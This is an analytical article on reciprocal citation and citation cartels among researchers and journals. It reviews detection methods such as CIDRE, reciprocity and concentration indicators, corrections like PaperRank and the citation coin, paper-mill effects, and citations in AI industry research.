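Successful physicists rely less on reciprocated citations. Li and colleagues followed 5,070 authors who published their first paper between 1970 and 1990, remained active for at least 20 years and wrote at least ten papers. An algorithm sorted them into four groups by how their citation counts grew. Towards the twentieth year of their careers, average excess reciprocity was around 0.1 in the most successful group (1.2% of the authors) and more than 0.2 in the least successful group (67.4%). The published version, *Reciprocity and impact in academic careers*, has the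 same four groups.

Li and colleagues also compared the quarter of authors with the highest excess reciprocity in their first ten years with the half who had the lowest, after matching them by number of papers. Over the next ten years, the first group received an average of 272.2 citations, about 18% fewer than the second group's 331.6.

But knowing an author's excess reciprocity hardly helps to predict later citations. Li and colleagues used regressions to predict authors' citations at year 20 from their paper and citation counts at year 10. The regressions explained 57% of the variation in citations per paper and 70% of the variation in total citations. Adding excess reciprocity left both figures unchanged to four decimal places. It had a statistically significant negative relationship with citations per paper, but not with total citations.

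These results are compatible because the matched comparison did not account for how many citations the authors already had at year 10. The high reciprocators may already have been less cited by then. If so, much of the later difference could be a continuation of the earlier one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that trading citations doesn't work. Imagine two authors, F and G, who each gain 20 citations by exchange:

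| Author | Other citations | Exchanged citations | Total | Exchanged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| G | 380 | 20 | 400 | 5% |

F is less successful than G and relies more on exchange, so exchange and success are negatively correlated. But exchange raised F's total from 40 to 60. To find out whether exchange helps, one would have to compare F's total with what F would have received without exchange, not with G's total.

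Success can also reduce reciprocity, since highly cited authors cannot return most of the citations they receive. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) describes how this imbalance tends to increase as a field grows, because authors with influential papers attract a growing share of citations. Authors whose work attracts little outside interest get a larger share of their citations from people they know, even if they never ask for any.

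The results also do not show that trading citations harms a career. To do harm, trading would have to put other readers off or take time away from better work, and Li and colleagues tested neither. They conclude that consistently good papers are the main cause of success and that exchanging citations cannot replace them. That may well be true, but they measured success by citations and had no separate measure of quality. The regressions support a narrower conclusion, that a history of reciprocity adds little to a prediction of future citations based on an author's past citations and number of papers.

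### Highly cited authors cite each other

Leading physicists disproportionately cite one another, even though excess reciprocity is low. Li and colleagues tested for a "rich club", a group of highly connected members who are also unusually closely connected to each other. They measured how strongly authors with more than a given number of citations cited one another, and compared the result with the null model. In the 2000s, the connections among authors with around 10,000 author-to-author citations were up to twice as strong as the null model predicted. The effect was much weaker in earlier decades.

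An author can belong to such a club and still have low reciprocity. If a physicist has received 10,000 citations and exchanged 500 with other leading physicists, those exchanges account for only 5% of the total, even if most of the physicist's own references go to members of the club. Those 500 citations may still be more than a less successful colleague receives from everyone.

Li and colleagues think that physicists increasingly prefer to cite others as successful as themselves. Leading physicists may also cite each other because they work on the same major problems and write the important papers on them. Large teams could also contribute, because when one ten-author paper cites another by the same ten people, it adds 90 citations between different members of the team. A single productive team can therefore include several of the leading physicists who cite each other.

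## How groups that over-cite each other are detected

Productive teams, narrow specialties and circles of friends can all produce dense mutual citation, so a method for finding cartels has to pick out a few suspicious groups from many ordinary ones. Fister and colleagues proposed one of the simplest rules. They start with a network showing how often each author has cited every other author, and flag any two who have each cited the other at least ten times. One version covers pairs who have written together, and another covers pairs who have not.

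Fister and colleagues tried this only on an artificial network, where a database query easily found the pairs above the threshold. The test shows that the query works, but not that such pairs are cartels. The rule also leaves out the comparison with other groups on the same subject that their own definition of a cartel requires. Two physicists who spend thirty years on one problem could well cite each other ten times. Fister and colleagues suggest that a share of each author's citations could replace the fixed number. That would be fairer to prolific authors, but not to people in small fields.

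### Donor and recipient journals

*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) compares citations between journals, rather than authors, with what one would expect from their subject. Its algorithm, CIDRE, looks for groups of "donor" and "recipient" journals, and a journal can be both. A donor gives an unusually large share of its citations to others in the group, and a recipient gets an unusually large share of its citations from them.

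The data come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that covered about 232 million papers in 48,821 journals. For each year, Kojaku and colleagues counted how often each journal cited papers that each other journal had published in the previous two years, since only those citations raise an impact factor. CIDRE then works as follows:

1. Sort the journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly match research fields.
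2. For each pair of journals, calculate how many citations one would give the other if only size and block mattered.
3. Keep only the links with significantly more citations than that. More than half of the citations on a link must also go to papers from the previous two years.
4. Give each journal a donor score, which is the share of all its outgoing citations that go to the group over these links, and a recipient score, which is the same share for incoming citations.
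5. Remove journals that score below 0.15 on both, recalculate the scores, and repeat until no more journals drop out.
6. Split what remains into connected groups, and keep those with more than 50 internal citations.

The expected number in step 2 depends on each journal's share of its block's citations. Suppose journals in one block cite journals in another 20,000 times. If journal P makes 2% of the first block's citations and journal Q receives 2% of the second block's, the null model predicts 20,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 8 citations from P to Q. If P actually cites Q 60 times, the link passes the test, and all 60 citations count towards the scores.

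Step 5 can set off a chain of removals. Suppose Q receives 400 citations in total, including the 60 from P and 20 from another journal whose link to Q also passed. Q's recipient score is 80/400, or 0.2. If P drops out, the score falls to 0.05, and Q drops out too unless its donor score is high enough.

### Comparing CIDRE with real suspensions

Kojaku and colleagues checked CIDRE against the journals that Clarivate had suspended from Journal Citation Reports, its annual list of impact factors. Clarivate had suspended 227 journals since 2007, mostly for citing themselves. Another 55 (including one that also cited itself too much) were in pairs where at least one journal cited the other excessively. Kojaku and colleagues merged overlapping pairs, which left 22 groups.

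CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups, 10 of them earlier than Clarivate. Three standard algorithms for finding communities in networks found none, because they mostly picked out ordinary research fields. Some of CIDRE's misses were due to gaps in the data. In one case, the excessive citations came from two papers that the database had dropped after their retraction, and CIDRE found the group once Kojaku and colleagues restored them.

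Comparing CIDRE's results with Clarivate's suspensions is a better check than most detectors get, but it isn't fully independent. Kojaku and colleagues chose the 0.15 threshold because every suspended recipient had received at least 15% of its citations from donors, and Clarivate also judges journals only by their citation patterns. The match shows that CIDRE can often predict Clarivate's decisions, but it doesn't establish that the journals colluded.

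The number of suspensions also varies too much to show how common manipulation is. Clarivate suspended 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, but only three journals in total in 2022. It suspended 17 in 2024, partly because it had added 7,200 journals to its reports, according to Retraction Watch. In 2025 it suspended 20, including the four for citation stacking. Suspended journals lose their impact factor but aren't immediately removed from Clarivate's Web of Science database, according to Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025).

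Publishers sometimes dispute these decisions. One of the four stacking cases in 2025 was Chemical Methodologies, which received 17% of all the citations made by another suspended journal, Applied Organometallic Chemistry. The head of its publisher told Retraction Watch that the two journals' subjects overlap. Wiley, the publisher of Applied Organometallic Chemistry, said an internal investigation had "found no integrity issues". In a comment below the article, Alexander Magazinov said he had told representatives of the journal a year earlier that one person had received at least 809 citations from six of its articles. If that is right, journal totals may obscure a pattern centered on one author.

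### What the flagged journals were doing

CIDRE also found 159 groups that Clarivate had not suspended. Kojaku and colleagues looked for the source of the excess citations and found that in 93 of these groups (58%), a single paper or author had made more than a fifth of the internal citations. In another 19, one paper or author had received a similarly large share. Of the rest, 26 groups had journals that shared at least one editor, and 21 had no obvious explanation of this kind.

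Some of these groups are clearly innocent. The Keats-Shelley Journal published a 42-page annual bibliography, 40 pages of which were references. It gave seven other literature journals 119 citations in 2016, without which their impact factors would have been at least 57% lower. A bibliography is supposed to list what other journals have published, so this case is better evidence of how fragile impact factors are in small fields than of the journal's motives.

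Other cases are harder to judge. Two crystallography journals cited one paper in a third journal 594 times in a year. The paper describes widely used software, and the two journals required authors who had used the software to cite it. Three surgery journals showed nearly the same pattern in 2019, when two of them cited a single paper in the third, the International Journal of Surgery, 483 times. The paper contains guidelines for writing up surgical cases, and the two journals made citing it a condition of submission. But here the paper's author was also an editor of the journal that benefited and of one of the journals that required the citation. A new version of the guidelines also came out just as the old one became too old to count towards the impact factor.

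Years later, Retraction Watch investigated the surgery journals' founder, Riaz Agha. *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon's publishing empire* (2026) describes how his journals required authors to cite guidelines he had helped write. A week after it appeared, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from six of the journals, including all three that CIDRE had flagged. Retraction Watch reported that the publisher then dropped some of its citation requirements, and that about 85% of journals Clarivate puts on hold in this way eventually lose their place in its database.

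Clarivate cited concerns about the quality of the journals' content, not their citations, so this should not be counted as a success for CIDRE. CIDRE did find an arrangement that raised an impact factor and stood to benefit an editor. But it also found the crystallography journals, which have similar numbers and no apparent conflict of interest of this kind. To tell the two cases apart, one has to read the submission guidelines and the lists of editors.

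### Authors in low-impact journals

*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* used publication records from 2020 to 2024 to look for unusual groups of authors. The study ranked journals by Eigenfactor, which gives more weight to citations from influential journals. It selected authors who had published at least 70% of their papers in the bottom quarter of journals in their subject, and matched them by subject and five-year h-index with authors who had published at least 70% in the top quarter. This gave 9,431 pairs.

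On average, authors in low-impact journals made 0.40% of their citations to past co-authors, excluding self-citations, compared with 0.06% for authors in high-impact journals, a ratio of 6.7. Of the people they cited, 0.42% also cited them, compared with 0.09% for authors in high-impact journals, a ratio of 4.7. Both habits look much more common in low-impact journals. They also look rare everywhere, but the percentages themselves mean little because the researchers sampled only about a tenth of authors and could not see an exchange of citations if either person was outside the sample.

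The ratios don't show that authors in low-impact journals trade more citations as favours. The researchers matched authors within only five broad subjects, one of which covers all the physical sciences. Several of the most unusual authors wrote for small regional journals, such as one on Korean soil science, and may have had few other people to cite.

The researchers combined two tests to find suspicious individuals. The first, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an author as unusual if few splits separate that author from everyone else. The second adds up how far an author is above average on six features, with the most weight on citing past co-authors and a good deal on reciprocity. The researchers flagged only the 277 authors that both tests identified as outliers.

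The researchers report a "purity" of 93.5%, meaning that 93.5% of the outliers came from the low-impact group. This figure doesn't measure how many outliers had manipulated anything. The researchers weighted each feature by how well it separated the two groups, and they set up the isolation forest to treat a marginal position in the citation network as suspicious. A detector built this way will mostly flag people in low-impact journals, whatever those people have done. The researchers did not establish misconduct by any of the outliers, and they warn that unusual patterns don't prove it.

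The 93.5% figure also conflicts with another result in the paper. It implies that about 259 of the 277 outliers were from the low-impact group. The researchers found public profiles for 189 outliers, of whom 162 were from that group. The other 97 would have to be among the outliers without a usable profile, but there were only 88 of those. The ratios for the outliers look wrong too. The outliers supposedly cite co-authors 6.7 times as much as everyone else and have 4.7 times the reciprocity, which are exactly the ratios between the two full groups. People selected for extreme values should stand out far more.

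Some authors probably got extreme scores because they had published so few papers. The ten with the highest scores had a median of five. One of them had written four papers and cited only one other person in the sample, who was also the only one who had cited them. That single relationship gave them a reciprocity rate of 100%, hundreds of times the average.

In the largest group of connected outliers, which had 23 members, citations went mainly from the outer members to a few central ones, particularly one author, rather than in both directions. They came in bursts in 2021 and 2024. The researchers call the outer members "sycophants", though they say the word implies no intent. Students who cite their supervisor would produce the same one-way pattern, and a project that published several papers at once could produce the bursts.

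### Adding the purpose of each citation

All these methods count citations regardless of their purpose. Gupta and colleagues tried to add this information for a network of 500,000 computer science papers with 4.9 million citations between them. They reasoned that a group whose members keep citing each other for no particular reason is more suspicious than one whose members use each other's methods.

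GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, first sorted about 206,000 citations into six types by purpose, including background and merely ceremonial mentions. SciBERT, a smaller model trained on these labels, then extended the labelling to about 2 million citations. It agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 77.5% of test cases but was much less reliable for ceremonial citations, which matter most here. SciBERT apparently worked from titles and abstracts, without the sentence containing the citation, and a citation's purpose is often hard to guess from titles and abstracts alone.

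An algorithm then divided the papers into communities that cite themselves heavily, and Gupta and colleagues scored each community on six features:

- how densely its papers cite each other;
- how many internal citations it has, relative to the number expected from its papers' citation totals;
- how often its papers cite each other back;
- what share of its internal citations are "superficial", meaning background or ceremonial;
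- whether papers with similar numbers of links tend to cite each other;
- how far its papers fall in a ranking when weak citations count for less.

The final score is the average of the six, after putting them on a common scale.

The top community has 1,079 papers and 8,603 internal citations, 254 times as many as expected. This ratio is weaker evidence of over-citing than it seems, because the expected number, about 34, is calculated as if all of computer science were one pool. Under that assumption, a paper on database indexing is as likely to cite a paper on computer graphics as another on indexing, if both have the same number of citations. Any small specialty would far exceed the expected number. The algorithm that formed the communities also searches for groups with more internal citations than expected, so part of the excess comes from the method itself.

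Classifying citations by purpose only slightly distinguishes the top community from the rest. Of its labelled internal citations, 64% were superficial, compared with 58% of all labelled citations. Nearly all of the superficial citations were background citations, which Gupta and colleagues themselves describe as "substantively relevant". Only 1% of all labelled citations were ceremonial. The second-ranked community has 22,125 papers, so it looks more like a research field than a citation ring.

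Gupta and colleagues checked their ranking by removing all the internal citations of the top five communities. This cut off about 6% of papers from the main network, whereas removing the same number of citations at random cut off almost none. The result confirms that the communities are tightly knit, but honest specialties are too. The researchers did not test the method on any known cartel, and they present the ranking as a list of communities for people to examine.

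Reciprocity alone had a correlation of only 0.07 with the final ranking, lower than the 0.17 for a random ordering. But this method compares papers, which can rarely cite each other, so the result doesn't show whether reciprocity between authors would be informative.

### How concentrated an author's citations are

One can also look at where a single author's citations come from, without identifying groups. In *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration*, Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024) propose three indicators of "orchestration", their term for using citations strategically to promote particular people. They calculated these indicators for 1.5 million authors in the Scopus database, all with more than five papers and at least 1,000 citations.

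One indicator is an author's **citations divided by the square of their h-index**. An h-index of 30 takes at least 30 papers with 30 citations each, or 900 citations, so the ratio can't be lower than 1. It is usually higher because many citations go to papers that already have more than enough to count toward the h-index, or that will never have enough. The median ratio was 4.1, or about 3,700 citations for an h-index of 30. The lowest 1% of authors had ratios below 2.45, or fewer than about 2,200 citations for the same h-index. A ratio that low could mean that somebody is directing citations to the papers that need them to raise the h-index, or that the author has many papers of similar interest and none that is cited far more than the rest.

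One measure is the number of citing authors behind half of an author's citations. It is calculated by finding the person who has cited the author in the most papers, setting those papers aside, and repeating with the rest until half the citations are covered. If an author has 1,000 citations, and the first three people account for 300, 120 and 80 of them, the number is three. The median was 36, and the lowest 1% were below about five. Authors can also appear on their own list, so heavy self-citation lowers the number too.

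One indicator is the number of co-authors with whom someone has written more than 50 papers. Most authors had none, and the top 1% had more than seven. The indicator is meant to catch large teams whose members all gain whenever the team cites itself.

A field's customs strongly affect these indicators. About 99% of authors with the most extreme values on the third indicator were in physics and astronomy, where huge collaborations are normal, so Evdaimon and colleagues excluded that field when they set the cut-offs for the second and third. Even without physics, mathematicians made up 9.4% of authors flagged by the second indicator but only 0.6% of all authors studied. Computing and communications researchers made up 11% of those flagged and 3.8% of all authors studied. Some of this overrepresentation may be due to manipulation, but authors in small specialties would also have few regular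 readers.

A 1% cut-off also flags 1% of authors even if everyone cites honestly. Evdaimon and colleagues stress that flagged authors tend to have high h-indexes, but the first indicator guarantees this, because anyone with at least 1,000 citations and a ratio below 2.45 must have an h-index of at least 21.

The overlap between the first two indicators provides somewhat better evidence. Outside physics, they jointly flagged 659 authors, compared with about 113 expected if the two were unrelated. This suggests that they often pick up the same thing, but heavy self-citation alone could explain the overlap. Evdaimon and colleagues did not compare their lists with known cases of manipulation, and they say that nobody should allege wrongdoing without further evidence. A later conference version, *Indicators of Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Concentration Patterns*, replaced "orchestration"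 in the title with the more neutral "concentration".

### How often a flag would be right

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people if manipulators are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 500 of 100,000 authors manipulate citations, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 400 manipulators and 1,990 innocent authors.

| | Authors | Flagged |
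|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 500 | 400 |
| Others | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,390 |

Only 400 of the 2,390 flags are correct, or about one in six. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.4%.

Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false flags, but probably by less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If they were independent and the second detector were as good as the first, the two would jointly flag 320 manipulators and about 40 others, so nearly 90% of flags would be right. But someone who works in a tiny field could have high reciprocity, many co-author citations and few citing authors just because the field is so small, and both detectors could flag them by mistake.

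The real rates for these studies of authors are unknown, because measuring them would require a large set of authors known to be honest or dishonest. Flags are still useful for deciding whose papers to read first. In the example, an investigator who read the work of flagged authors would find a manipulator about 33 times as often as one who picked authors at random.

### Whether a cartel has to be reciprocal

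Honest specialists also cite each other, so reciprocity doesn't prove that a group is a cartel. And a cartel can work without any two members citing each other. Three authors can cite in a circle, with A citing B, B citing C and C citing A. All three gain citations, but none cites the person who cited them. Or the other members can all cite one person. The table gives the results of three measures for such arrangements, assuming each arrow stands for 20 citations and nobody else cites these people.

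| Arrangement | Pairs with at least ten citations each way | Share of citations reciprocated | Citing authors behind half the citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B and B → A | One | 100% | One for each author |
| A → B, B → C, C → A | None | 0% | One for each author |
| Five authors → F | None | 0% | Three for F |

Only the last column reveals all three. CIDRE's scores would also detect the equivalent arrangements among journals, because they don't require citations to be mutual.

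Several of the more persuasive cases involve one-way citation. The surgery journals that required authors to cite the guidelines needed no citations in return. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* describes another case, which involved identical reference lists. Such lists were rare in legitimate work in a separate citation network, so they are a more specific warning sign than dense mutual citation.

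People who cite someone without being cited back may get something else in return that citation data don't record, such as an accepted paper, a place on an author list or money. If a cartel is a group that sets out to inflate citation counts, these arrangements can qualify even if no citation is returned. Fister and colleagues' definition requires members to cite each other. That can cover a circle where each member cites the next, but not a group that only cites one person.

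## How reciprocal citation changes citation metrics, and what corrections remove

Most people who cite their friends will never show up in a search for citation cartels, and databases count their citations like any others. How much such a citation raises a metric depends on the metric, and sometimes on which paper is cited.

### What one extra citation does

An author whose six papers have 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 citations has 40 citations in total and an h-index of 4, because only four of the papers have at least five citations. If a former co-author then cites the fifth paper, the total rises by 2.5%, to 41. But the h-index rises by 25%, to 5, because five papers now have at least five citations each. If the co-author cited the most cited paper instead, the h-index would stay at 4.

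Reaching 6 would take five more citations, one each for the fourth and fifth papers and three for the sixth. Friends who chose their references carefully could therefore raise the h-index by half while adding only 15% to the total. The h-index tends to grow with the square root of total citations, so 15% more citations would normally raise it by only about 7% if nobody targeted them.

Other metrics give more weight to citations from influential papers. They build on PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages, and the Eigenfactor applies the same idea to journals. Strumia and Torre (2018), in *Biblioranking fundamental physics*, applied it to about a million physics papers. They call the result PaperRank:

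PaperRank = base + 0.99 × the sum, over all citing papers, of (citing paper's PaperRank / its number of references)

Every paper has the same small base amount. If we set it to 1, a new paper that nobody has cited has a rank of 1. With 30 references, it adds 0.99/30, or 0.033, to the rank of each paper it cites. A paper with a rank of 100 and 30 references adds 3.3. A ring of obscure papers therefore gains little from each citation. It can gain more by also citing the papers that cite its members. If 30 other uncited papers, each with 30 references, cite the new paper, its rank nearly doubles, and so does the amount it adds to each paper it cites.

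The weighting can reverse a ranking. The most cited paper in the database, by Juan Maldacena, had 13,242 citations and a PaperRank of 5,239. A 1934 paper by Werner Heisenberg had 102 citations but a PaperRank of 29,851, because so much later physics builds on papers that cite it.

Strumia and Torre write that in the short run, PaperRank closely follows ordinary citation counts, and authors can inflate it with self-citations in much the same way. This qualifies their earlier claim that PaperRank "cannot be easily artificially inflated". It takes 10 to 20 years to become more informative than a citation count, which is too late for a committee choosing between young applicants.

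Strumia and Torre also rank authors directly, giving more weight to citations from highly ranked authors. Unlike papers, authors can cite each other, so credit can circulate among them. Strumia and Torre limit this by using a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99. Suppose two authors cite only each other and nobody else cites them. If the base is again 1, each author's rank is R = 1 + 0.9R, so R is 10, ten times the rank of an author without citations. An author who cites only their own work gets the same rank, but removing self-citations would not correct the inflation from reciprocal citation.

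Ordinary citation exchange has a much smaller effect. If each author uses a tenth of their references to cite the other and the rest go to people who never cite them, the equation becomes R = 1 + 0.09R, so R is about 1.1.

Weighting citations by author rank gives less influence to circles of obscure authors and more to circles of eminent ones. When Strumia and Torre used author ranks to pick out notable recent papers, they removed self-citations because famous authors citing themselves would otherwise have dominated the list. They did not remove citations between famous colleagues, although leading physicists cite each other unusually often.

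### Dropping self-citations and co-author citations

The simplest correction is to exclude self-citations and citations from co-authors. Suppose that 9 of the 41 citations in the example are self-citations and 10 are from co-authors, including the new one to the fifth paper.

| Paper | All citations | Without self-citations | Without self-citations and co-author citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
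| 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 32 | 22 |
| h-index | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Dropping self-citations leaves the co-author's new citation in the total, but the h-index is then 4 with or without it. Dropping co-author citations removes the new citation from the total as well.

Strumia and Torre call the removal of self-citations "an arbitrary choice", partly because there are several ways to do it. One can remove only authors' citations to their own papers, or every citation between papers that share any author. If Ana writes a paper without Ben and cites their joint work, the citation still counts for Ben under the first rule but not under the second.

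The broad rule penalizes large collaborations. The ATLAS collaboration's paper reporting the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors. A citation to it from any of them would count as a self-citation for all the others, many of whom that person has probably never met. Excluding past co-authors would also remove citations from anyone who had previously written with any of the 2,932, which could be much of the field.

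Removing self-citations and citations from past co-authors could also leave a lone specialist with almost no citations, however good the work is. Someone who has spent twenty years on a subject that few others study has good reason to cite their own earlier results. If the only other experts are former students, most of the remaining citations will come from past co-authors.

Both exclusions are also easy to avoid. If members of a ring never write papers together, all the citations they exchange are distant citations. Bought citations usually survive too. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers generated 20 articles with a language model, listed an invented person as an author, and set up a Google Scholar profile for that person. They then bought 50 citations from a company. The invented author had no past co-authors, so excluding citations from past co-authors would have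 removed none of the 50.

Scopus and Web of Science have long let users see citation totals without self-citations, but Google Scholar profiles don't show them. None of the three has a standard filter for citations from past co-authors or for returned citations, so excluding those requires working from the underlying records. The companies sometimes exclude researchers rather than citations. In November 2023, according to a news article reposted by NYU, Clarivate left more than 1,000 researchers off its list of highly cited researchers because of concerns about citation gaming and extreme numbers of publications.

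### Subtracting returned citations

Subtracting reciprocated citations removes exchanges between people who have never written together, which excluding co-authors' citations would leave in. But it does not remove one-way citations, including those that reviewers demand and those in a ring where author A cites B, B cites C, and C cites A.

Subtracting every reciprocated citation also removes many honest ones. About a fifth of author-to-author citations in the Physical Review data were reciprocated, and two people who are the only experts on a subject could lose nearly all their citations. A milder correction subtracts only the reciprocated citations beyond the number a null model predicts. If an author has 10 citations, 5 of them reciprocated, and the null model predicts 3.75, the author loses 1.25 citations instead of 5.

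The h-index creates a further problem, because citations are matched between pairs of people rather than paper by paper. Suppose a colleague has cited three of an author's papers once each, and the author has cited the colleague twice. Two of the three citations are reciprocated, but nothing determines which two. If one of the three raised the author's fifth most-cited paper from 4 citations to 5, the author's h-index may depend on which two are removed.

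A correction meant to discourage unnecessary references could also discourage necessary ones. Authors could protect their totals by not citing people who cite them, even when those people have done the most relevant work.

### Sharing credit among authors and references

Strumia and Torre's "individual citations" divide credit without excluding anyone. Each paper has one unit of credit, which is split equally among its references, and each reference's share is split equally among its authors. If a paper with 40 references cites a paper by two people, each of them gets 1/40 × 1/2, or 0.0125 units.

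This correction keeps all in-group citations, but longer reference lists no longer create more credit. If a reviewer persuades an author to add four references to a list of 36, those four share a tenth of the credit from that paper, and the original 36 share the remaining nine tenths. Adding names to a paper doesn't create credit either, because its authors share the credit it receives.

Friends can still gain by giving each other a larger share of their references, or by writing more papers. A paper with five references, all to friends, gives them one unit of credit, while a review that cites the same five papers among 200 others gives them about 0.024 units.

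Members of large experimental collaborations dominated the physics rankings by total citations and h-index. After the division, theorists, who usually write in small groups, moved to the top. The ATLAS paper's 7,763 citations come to about 2.6 per author before the division by references.

Equal shares are unfair to whoever did most of the work. Strumia and Torre use them because fundamental physicists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what. They also note that dividing by the number of references mildly penalises authors in fields with long reference lists.

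### The citation coin

Strumia and Torre's most ambitious correction is the citation coin, which treats a citation as a payment from the citing author to the cited one. An author's coin is the individual citations they have received minus those they have given, so self-citations cancel out.

They derive the coin by asking what remains after removing every possible exchange. For four authors, a table of who has given how much credit to whom has 16 entries. Removing self-citations leaves 12. Keeping only the difference between what two people have given each other leaves six, one for each pair. These can still contain circles of three or four authors. If A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, all equally, everyone receives as much as they give, so removing the circle doesn't change anyone's balance. Removing all circles leaves only the four balances. These add up to zero, so three of them determine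 the fourth.

Because every paper gives away exactly one unit of credit, the coin has a simple form:

citation coin = individual citations received − number of papers written, each divided by its number of authors

The physicist Edward Witten had 3,379 individual citations and the equivalent of about 294 solo papers. Subtracting the second from the first gives a coin of 3,085. Authors who write many rarely cited papers can have a negative coin, and some did.

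The coin does catch circles that a search for mutual citation would miss. Strumia and Torre go further and say that no group can increase its coin through internal citations. But that isn't quite right, because every paper costs one unit no matter whom it cites. Suppose two authors each write a new solo paper with 20 references, and can choose how many of them go to the other's earlier solo papers:

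| References to the other author | Credit each receives | Cost to each | Change in each author's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two authors can't gain net credit this way, however many papers they write. This is an improvement on a raw citation count, which they could raise without limit. But they are still better off citing each other than citing strangers, because they keep the credit between them.

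The average paper has a coin of zero, but because a few papers receive most of the citations, many honest papers must have a negative coin. In the physics database, 4% of papers received half of all citations, while the half with fewer than four citations each received only 2% in total. Two authors who wrote worthless papers and cited only each other would break even, and so score above the people who wrote those honest papers.

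The coin is fairer to small fields than the exclusions are. Specialists who mostly cite each other break even instead of losing their citations. But a lone specialist who relies on methods from a larger field loses credit with every paper and may get little back, because few researchers there need the specialist's results.

It also penalises young authors, because publishing lowers their score immediately and citations take time to arrive. This affected even Witten, who came eighth by individual citations for papers published after 2010 but was not in the top 30 by citation coin. Strumia and Torre suggest a variant that adds up only the papers with a positive balance. This helps young authors, but it also lets people write papers just to cite their friends without lowering their own scores. If a group writes ten papers that nobody cites, and each gives a quarter of its references to one older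 paper by the group, that paper gains 2.5 units. The full coin would subtract ten units from the group's score for the new papers, but the variant would ignore them.

### What paper mills add to citation counts

Barnett and colleagues analysed 33,159 cancer papers and measured how much organised citing can inflate a metric. They studied paper mills, not reciprocal citation among co-authors, so their analysis doesn't show how much co-authors inflate each other's counts. They first posted it on the preprint server bioRxiv, and it had appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by mid-October 2026.

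The papers came out between 2012 and 2023. The researchers' language model flagged 12.3% of them as suspicious, including at least one in every journal except Nature Cancer. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that flagged papers received 50 to 100% more citations than others within one to three years of publication, yet had fewer readers and were opened less often online. High citation counts with low readership are suspicious because popular research should attract both citations and readers.

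Xu reported that the difference in citations was largest in the first years after publication and then shrank. Those early years matter most for a journal's impact factor. The researchers estimated that flagged papers may have raised the two-year citation rate of the Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research by 10 to 21% a year, so a true rate of 10 citations per paper would appear as 11 to 12.1. The journal's publisher, BMC, said it was reviewing the findings.

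How far to trust these figures depends partly on the model, which was apparently the one described in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included Barnett, trained it on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers and of papers they presumed to be genuine. The model classified papers with 91% accuracy, but they stress that a flag is "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct".

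The supposedly genuine papers came from four leading journals, from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, and from a list of highly cited Taiwanese papers. An honest but formulaic paper in an ordinary journal may resemble the retracted papers more than these. If the model flags such papers at random, they should make the two groups more alike, so the true difference in citations would be larger than the measured one. But if it tends to flag papers on fashionable subjects, the subjects could account for part of the difference. The low readership is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

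Excluding self-citations and co-author citations would probably remove few citations between paper-mill products. Scancar and colleagues point out that mills group authors who have never worked together, so most of these citations would appear to be between unconnected researchers. The citations also don't need to be reciprocal, since a mill can have each new paper cite its older ones.

Comparing citations with readership might work better, because it doesn't depend on who knows whom. But people can inflate downloads too, probably more easily than citations. Strumia and Torre set the factor in their PaperRank formula at 0.99. With download figures, they could have fitted it to how physicists read, but the preprint server arXiv keeps those figures private so that authors won't be tempted to inflate them.

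## Whether AI companies cite themselves and each other more than expected

Researchers at the same company often know each other's work well, even if they have never written a paper together. Excluding citations from co-authors would still count citations between colleagues who haven't written together. Researchers could also cite work from other companies more than it deserves, which would raise the citation counts of company research as a whole.

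Papers with company ties receive many citations, and they cite each other somewhat more than other papers cite them. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether particular AI companies return each other's citations more than a null model predicts.

### Citations to papers that companies fund

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They looked up each paper's funding in Scopus, which takes this information mainly from the acknowledgements, and compared three groups:

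| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

On average, industry-funded papers received almost twice as many citations as papers with public or non-profit funding. Multiplying these averages by the numbers of papers gives about 6.7 million citations, but elsewhere in the study Gnewuch and colleagues report only 2.3 million citations to AI papers up to 2022. Citations made after 2022 may explain some of the gap.

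The title refers to Big Tech, but the "industry" group includes any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. The study also groups papers by funding rather than employment, so a university team that thanks Google for a grant counts as industry-funded, while a team of Google employees who thank no funder counts as unfunded. The results therefore provide little evidence about how companies' own researchers cite. They also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because Gnewuch and colleagues could not match it in their version of Scopus.

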